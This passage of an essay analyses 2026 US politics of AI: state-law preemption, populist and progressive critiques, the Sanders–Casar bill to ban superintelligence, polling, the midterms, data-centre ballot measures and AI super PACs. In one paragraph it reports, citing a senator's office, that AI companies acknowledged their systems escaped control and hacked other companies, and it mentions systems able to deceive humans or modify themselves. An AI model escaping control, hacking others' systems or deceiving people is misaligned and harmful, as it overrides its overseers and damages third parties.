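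Republican voters liked preemption less than their leaders did. The best evidence is a survey from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that had already warned against preemption. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people, in a national sample and larger samples from Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. Nationally, 62% of voters wanted states to be free to regulate how businesses and households use AI.

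In an experiment within the survey, each respondent heard that the Republican or the Democrat running for Congress in their district held one position on AI, and said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. For preemption, the position was that the candidate "supported laws limiting state AI regulation". Republican-aligned voters were close to neutral on this nationally. But in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, it made them less likely to vote for Republican candidates, while in the most Democratic states it made them more likely to.

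Toscano and Stone warn against relying too heavily on what people say about switching their votes. The wording also omits the national standard that Sacks says would replace the state laws, and this probably made preemption less attractive. But random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair, and fear of AI doesn't easily explain the difference between states. More likely, Republicans in Louisiana trust their own legislature, while Republicans in California would welcome the federal government overruling theirs. If so, they were judging preemption by which party would write the rules.

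### What the populists object to

Toscano and Stone also tested five quotations without naming the speakers. The most popular was Pope Leo XIV's, with 60% agreeing that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment". 44% agreed with Hawley that AI is "against the working man, his liberty and his worth". Only 35% agreed with Sacks about cutting red tape so that American companies win, and 32% agreed with Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation.

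Hawley's argument is about class, but most of his legislative demands concern children. In March 2026 a Los Angeles court found Meta and YouTube liable for making their products addictive. Hawley called the verdict "hugely significant" and urged Congress to ban AI chatbots for minors. His fellow Republican Kat Cammack of Florida did not think the verdict was a bombshell, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026).

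Some on the right do raise the prospect of human replacement. Hawley attacks transhumanism in the same 2025 speech that contains his line about the working man. Bannon, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, has employed Joe Allen as "transhumanism editor" on his *War Room* programme. Allen's book *Dark Aeon* (2023) describes a war against humanity. For religious conservatives the themes are hard to separate, because someone who believes that God gave humans a special status has a reason to oppose both a chatbot posing as a child's friend and a machine that governs.

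Voters may not see it that way. Toscano and Stone came closest to the subject when they asked voters which harms should bring an AI company major fines. 69% chose an AI that goes rogue and shuts down a power plant, and 70% chose one that persuades a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Wanting the company fined, as they would the maker of a dangerous car, is far from wanting nobody to build the technology.

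Trump talks about AI mainly as a race with China. In mid-September 2026 he called fears that it would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. A week later at the United Nations he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI and said he would call it "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In October, the Washington Examiner reported, he created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He softened in early November, telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose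 any form of robust regulation". Although his tone changed a good deal over these ten weeks, he always treated superintelligence as something a country can own, and de Garis's question arises only if no country can own it.

### The charge of distraction

The left's first big quarrel about superintelligence was over whether to discuss it at all. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. In it, the institute asked whether people should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which is close to de Garis's question.

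Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, replied within days with two co-authors. They argued that AI's harms come from what people and companies do with it now. They said companies exploit the workers who label data, take writing and art without consent, flood the public with synthetic media that repeats old prejudices, and concentrate power in a few hands. In their view, talking about powerful digital minds shifts the blame from companies to machines. They wanted rules on transparency and accountability, which a legislature could write without deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

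Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extended the attack in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym covers transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, overlapping movements that have shaped both the AI companies and the safety community. (The cosmism here is mainly that of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wants humans and machines to spread through space together.) Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to 20th-century eugenics. They argue that the same ideal of a superior mind leads some people to race toward it and others to fear it, while everyone else suffers the harm. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, so engineers should build tools with a defined purpose.

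By 2025 the critique had moved further toward economics. In *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued that people who predict doom and people who predict paradise both advertise AI by presenting it as nearly all-powerful. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that companies use the promise of human-level AI to excuse present costs and to win public money and influence. The quarrel with safety advocates has continued into 2026. Gage describes the two camps as rivals for "regulatory oxygen" and says the TESCREAL fight has left "open wounds".

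Safety advocates reply that a society can deal with more than one risk. Dan Hendrycks, who organized a 2023 statement on extinction risk, made this point at the time, and some evidence now supports it. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about the public, but Gebru and Bender were at least as concerned about legislators, who have limited time to spend on AI.

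Events have also made the danger harder to dismiss. By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their systems had escaped control and hacked into other companies, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Gebru and Bender could still answer that the companies built those systems and should be responsible for them, but they would be conceding that control can be lost.

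### Who owns AI and who gains

Many progressives now skip the question of what AI is. Gage calls them AI Populists and says their defining question is "who has power?" Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, used the same label earlier this year when he urged Democrats to stand with working people who believe AI will turn "a few billionaires into trillionaires" and make millions poorer (Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*).

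Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has the most direct plan. In June he proposed a sovereign wealth fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. His plan applies de Garis's 20th-century question about capital to AI. Sacks gave the traditional answer, calling the plan a "stupidity tax" and warning against nationalization, Fortune reported.

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also want to halt construction of AI data centres until there are national safeguards. Their conditions include protecting workers from displacement and keeping electricity costs down, according to Converge Digest.

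Unions have taken different sides depending on what work their members do, and their positions don't require a view on machine rule. The building trades want the construction jobs and resist the moratorium. Actors and screenwriters are fighting for consent and payment when companies train models on their work. The American Federation of Teachers helps fund the Guardrails Alliance, a political group that wants stronger AI rules. Gage reports that the AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, has not brought the unions to a common position.

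### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The hardest case for the absorption view is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. The first definition covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

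The bill would also pause advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department writes safety rules. It would ban systems with warning signs such as the ability to deceive humans or modify themselves. A company that broke the ban would face dissolution, and a person would face up to 20 years in prison. The United States would have to seek similar bans abroad.

A system only has to match people to meet the definition, which is well short of a godlike machine. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, and the company's president said it might be powerful enough to be artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The ban might therefore apply to a product already on sale.

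This is a Terran demand, and it is stricter than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence because the ban is permanent. Sanders frames it in terms of class. In his announcement, he promises to stop "AI oligarchs" and says that the future of humanity cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

The summary of Sanders's bill has no exception for a publicly owned lab, although he already has a plan for public ownership, which would solve the problem if it were only the oligarchs. He told the Associated Press that he did not want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control", an objection that applies whoever owns the machine (Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The older politics therefore explains who proposed the ban and how they are arguing for it, but not the ban itself.

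The bill's supporters don't fit a simple pattern either. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, including an engineer who thinks an "existential catastrophe for humanity" is the most likely outcome of the present course. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group led by the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but declined to back the ban and asked for a "more measured approach". In the House, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, had already offered an alternative with voluntary guidelines for AI agents, Common Dreams reported.

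Progressives want the superintelligence ban to be a priority for Congress and for Democrats who run for president in 2028 (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Casar will lead their caucus again in the new Congress and meet weekly with the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries (Birenbaum, 2026, *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority*). If Casar wins the party over and Republicans stay with Trump, Americans will argue about whether to build superintelligence, as de Garis expected, but along party lines.

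### Two divided parties

Neither party has yet absorbed AI to the point of having a position on it, as Democrats do on abortion. AI still divides both parties internally, which makes it a cross-cutting issue. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, called the data centre moratorium "idiocy", and Republicans defeated their own president's plan for preemption.

Gage's guide makes the best case for seeing it this way. It divides AI politics into six factions, including the safety camp, the ethics camp, the tech right and the AI Populists, and it finds quarrels within the right, the left and the unions. It also describes a "horseshoe" coalition against preemption that put Sanders and Elizabeth Warren on the same side as Bannon, Hawley and Marjorie Taylor Greene. In September, Sanders and Bannon attended the same AI conference in Washington. The Higher Ground Institute is a sister organization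 of Higher Ground Labs, which invests in technology for Democratic campaigns. The guide is written for people who want to build coalitions, and they have reason to hope that this one is stronger than it looks.

Most of these splits are also older than the AI debate. The Republican party's business wing and its populists already disagreed about trade and the power of large companies, as Warner and Sanders did about most of economic policy. The building trades fought environmentalists over oil pipelines long before they fought anyone over data centres. A new political axis ought to divide these factions as well as the parties, but so far each faction has mostly argued about AI with its usual opponents.

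The horseshoe coalition is the best sign of something new, but its main achievement has been to stop a law. A Republican defending states' rights and a socialist attacking Big Tech could both vote against it while disagreeing about everything else. To pass a law, they would have to agree on what they want. Blackburn, who helped lead the revolt in 2025, was bargaining with the White House a year later, and Sanders and Casar launched their ban without a Republican partner.

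## What polls and the 2026 US midterms show

Voters, unlike politicians, can avoid taking a position on AI. Polls from 2026 contain evidence both for de Garis's forecast and for the view that AI is becoming another left-right issue. The midterm elections on 3 November show how people voted, but the campaigns were much more about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, than about AI itself.

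### Opinion follows party part of the way

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of American adults, one of 1,330 people in February and March and one of 1,320 in June and July. Most respondents took part in both. The table shows some answers from the second survey and counts people who lean toward a party as members of it.

| Answer in June–July 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
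|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI will have a negative impact on the environment | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| AI will have a negative impact on jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| AI will have a negative impact on children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| AI will have a negative impact on the US overall | 41% | 36% | 5 |

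Democrats and Republicans are furthest apart on regulation and the environment, which they argued about long before AI. On whether AI will be bad for the country, the gap between them is small enough to be chance. How much people use AI predicts that opinion far better than party does: 54% of those who had not used it in the past month expected a negative impact, against 29% of heavy users. Party is the better predictor of views on regulation, where Democrats and Republicans are 22 points apart and non-users and heavy users only 8. So party matters most when the question is what the government should do, which is roughly what we would expect if the parties were starting to absorb the issue. That process has not gone very far, since most Republicans also want more regulation and only 9% of them think there is too much.

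Voters in the two parties differ little on preemption, which split Republicans in Congress. In the spring, Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. Fifteen percent of each party chose the states. Democrats were somewhat more likely than Republicans to choose the federal government (57% to 47%), and a third of all respondents weren't sure. The Institute for Family Studies found that most voters want states to be free to regulate. The two findings are compatible, because someone can want the federal government to lead without wanting it to overrule the states.

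Opinions look much more partisan once a question mentions Trump. *Trump and AI*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters from mid-September 2026, found that Democrats put safety ahead of innovation by 80% to 10% and Republicans did so by 73% to 18%. In the same poll, 40% of Republicans but only 4% of Democrats approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, and another 42% of Republicans had no opinion. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), from a progressive polling project, found in early October that slightly more respondents trusted Democrats than Republicans on AI, but many trusted neither party or didn't know.

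Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three other political scientists found a closer link between AI and existing politics. In November 2023 they surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians through the pollster YouGov, asking whether AI would replace workers or complement them, and how it would affect wages, hiring and prices. They then used latent class analysis to group respondents by their beliefs about AI rather than by age, gender or income. This method assumes that the population contains a few hidden groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer. It finds the group sizes and probabilities that best fit the answers, then estimates which group each respondent most likely belongs to.

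*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) identifies four types of people by their beliefs about AI. Complementers think it will help workers do more, Substituters think it will replace them, Skeptics doubt it will have its promised effects, and Uncertains don't know. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that these beliefs line up closely with existing political preferences, so politicians could easily turn them into a partisan dispute. People who feel threatened want to delay or prevent job losses, while optimists prefer retraining and help for workers who have to move.

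This is good evidence for absorption, but the Substituters' policy views point the other way. Magistro reports that they are more likely to favour immigration restrictions, taxes on automation and heavy regulation of AI. In American politics the first position belongs to the right and the other two mostly to the left, so a politician seeking Substituters' votes would have to take positions from both sides. The survey is also three years old, and it asked only about economics, so it could not have found a group of Cosmists or Terrans even if one existed.

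Democrats use AI at work more than Republicans do because more of them have jobs where it is useful. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) used Gallup's panel of American workers and found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they compared people with the same level of education, and it reversed when they also compared people in the same occupations and industries. They could not, however, account for a difference in whether people expect AI to displace workers. The parties were about equally likely to expect this through 2025, but they were 4.2 points apart by early 2026. That gap is small, but it is recent and concerns beliefs, which parties can influence more easily than occupations.

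Politicians show almost the reverse of the pattern among voters. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports scores that journalists gave every member of Congress, from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), based on votes and public statements. The average Republican and the average Democrat scored close together on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy. Congress split clearly by party only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Close averages can hide deep splits within each party, such as those over preemption.

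Many Republican voters disagree with Trump about data centres, which suggests that voters do not simply take their views on AI from party leaders. Trump wrote in August that communities should reject data centres only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". But Annenberg found that Republican opposition to a local data centre had already risen from 39% in the spring to 54% in the summer, a slightly larger increase than among Democrats. In an October CNBC poll, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 40% of MAGA supporters opposed a data centre within ten miles of their home, while 29% were in favour.

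### How much AI mattered to voters

Nearly all voters can share an opinion without it deciding their votes. The polls on how much AI mattered to voters seem contradictory at first. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), over half of voters told exit pollsters that AI data centres were a major factor in their vote. A week after the election, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that in his survey AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

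Both numbers can be right, because the pollsters asked different things. In the exit poll, voters rated data centres as a factor and could call several other issues major too. Cygnal asked what had driven their vote, so they had to choose between AI and the other issues on the list. A voter who is angry about her electricity bill and blames the data centre down the road may call data centres a major factor, but if she can choose only one issue, she will probably choose the cost of living. An NBC News poll in October supports this reading. Only 3% named AI data centres as the country's most important issue, while the largest group named the cost of living, and Reason notes that electricity prices are voters' main worry about data centres.

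The exit poll probably overstates the effect on votes. Its pollsters mentioned data centres by name to voters just after a campaign in which Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million, by Newsweek's count, on advertisements against data centres. Cygnal's 1% is probably too low, because it leaves out everyone for whom AI was the second or third reason. When Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents also put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

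Voters whose opinion on data centres conflicted with their party loyalty are more informative. Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but Democrats were already more likely to oppose them, so this does not show that the issue changed many votes.

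On 3 November, local ballot measures let voters decide on data centres separately from candidates, and 40 of the 41 results went against data centres, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed development, including five complete bans (three in Ohio and one each in California and Florida) and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. They rejected 13 that favoured it. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to review certain large developments. For the year to mid-November, the total was 46 out of 47, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026).

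Measures usually reach the ballot only where someone is already angry, so these places are not a random sample. But Mills reports that Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, sees little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions. Opposition to data centres therefore crosses party lines, at least locally. That may not change the party system, because a Republican in Ohio could vote to ban the data centre and then vote for every Republican on the same ballot.

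Candidates campaigned on data centres. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews took a Senate seat from Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline". According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres. A poll for the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in contested areas (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026)).

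Democrats were winning nearly everywhere, however. They won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, and by 5 November they had also gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures. Trump and his party were unpopular on almost every subject, so many issues could explain the Republican losses. Newsweek points out that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost at the time were AI boosters, but it doesn't make the more important comparison with Republicans who were skeptical of AI and ran in equally difficult districts. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, which complicates the claim that data centres won the election. That might be because Republicans in those races had turned against data centres too, or because Democrats in trouble were more likely to try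 the subject.

### What the super PACs got for their money

Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that those focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, as one would expect for an issue that cuts across party lines.

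Their biggest fight was within one party, in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future opposed him more than any other candidate and spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and did not share Leading the Future's preference for light regulation.

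Neither network spent much on close races in November. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, which found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent around $10 million on the general election, most of it on candidates in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Graham, who lost. Molly White, who tracks political spending by technology companies, counts crypto and AI money together in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). She reports that the industries' side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Much of that money came from crypto companies, which had their own reasons for spending it.

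The Democratic wave makes it hard to tell what effect the AI money had. Most of the Republicans the networks backed in close races lost, whether Leading the Future or Public First had chosen them. If voters had been punishing candidates for taking money from accelerationists, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's, so the losses more likely reflect a bad year for Republicans. Still, pressure groups that want to reorganize politics have to make politicians afraid of them, and neither network did. Altman had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

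### Power bills, jobs and superhuman machines

The issue that united Republicans and Democrats this year was where to put large buildings. Bonatesta reports that Grove City, Ohio, for example, now requires a public vote on any development that would cover more than 50 acres or use very large amounts of power or water. The rule would also apply to a steelworks. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI, told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption", meaning higher utility bills for voters and tax breaks for developers.

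Persily believes that wider anxieties about AI affect how people see data centres. Buchanan's focus groups called them "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard from voters who felt that the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control. If such worries lie behind the opposition, a vote against a data centre might in effect be a Terran vote, cast by someone who has no other way to stop AI.

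General unease about AI may add to hostility to data centres, but it can't explain why that hostility grew so quickly. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to a local data centre rose by 12 points between the spring and the summer, while the share of people who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance. The same pattern appears among the 1,241 people who answered both times. Heavy users of AI are far less gloomy about it than people who never use it, but they were almost as likely to oppose a data centre (60% compared with 64%). Navigator found that opinion of AI improved in the last weeks of the campaign, from 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable in September to 46% and 45% in October.

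Jobs are closer to de Garis's subject, because machines that can do everyone's work might eventually be able to run without people. Annenberg found that 58% expected AI to have a negative effect on employment. But people can fear for their wages without having a view on which species should be dominant, and the remedies that Borwein and her colleagues tested, such as retraining and taxes on automation, are ordinary economic policy. Annenberg's two surveys covered 13 possible effects of AI, from medical research to the creative arts, but did not include machines escaping human control.

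The American public is warier of superhuman AI than de Garis's lecture audiences, which split about evenly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Sixty-four percent thought superhuman AI should not be built until it is provably safe and controllable, or should never be built, and only 5% wanted fast development without regulation. The institute has an interest in the result, and the 64% combines Terrans with people who would go ahead once superhuman AI was proven safe. But even a large correction would leave the enthusiasts heavily outnumbered. De Garis's gut feeling that most people would be afraid matched public opinion better than the votes at his lectures did, and opinion this lopsided leaves the parties little to divide over.

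Respondents disagree more when the choice is harder. In the October CNBC poll, nearly 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% preferred a pause. Respondents give nothing up by putting safety ahead of innovation, as 73% of Republicans did in September, but a pause has drawbacks and Trump opposes it. The 27% are a sizeable minority, and a politician who wanted to split the Republican party over AI could start with them. Their reasons might differ from de Garis's, though, since someone can want a pause because of concerns about jobs, children or Chinese spying, and "advanced AI" need not mean a machine more intelligent than humanity.

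Evidence from other countries is thinner, which matters for a forecast about the whole species. Putois (2026), in *L'IA a gagné les marchés*, reports that a seven-country poll by the consultancy FGS Global found a broad turn against AI. He adds that political leaders, who used to be more favourable, are turning too. The backlash therefore extends beyond America and Trump, but a general loss of trust is compatible with either theory. Voters in all seven countries could sour on AI while the left blames its owners, the right blames foreigners and globalists, and no party forms around the question of whether humanity should have a successor.
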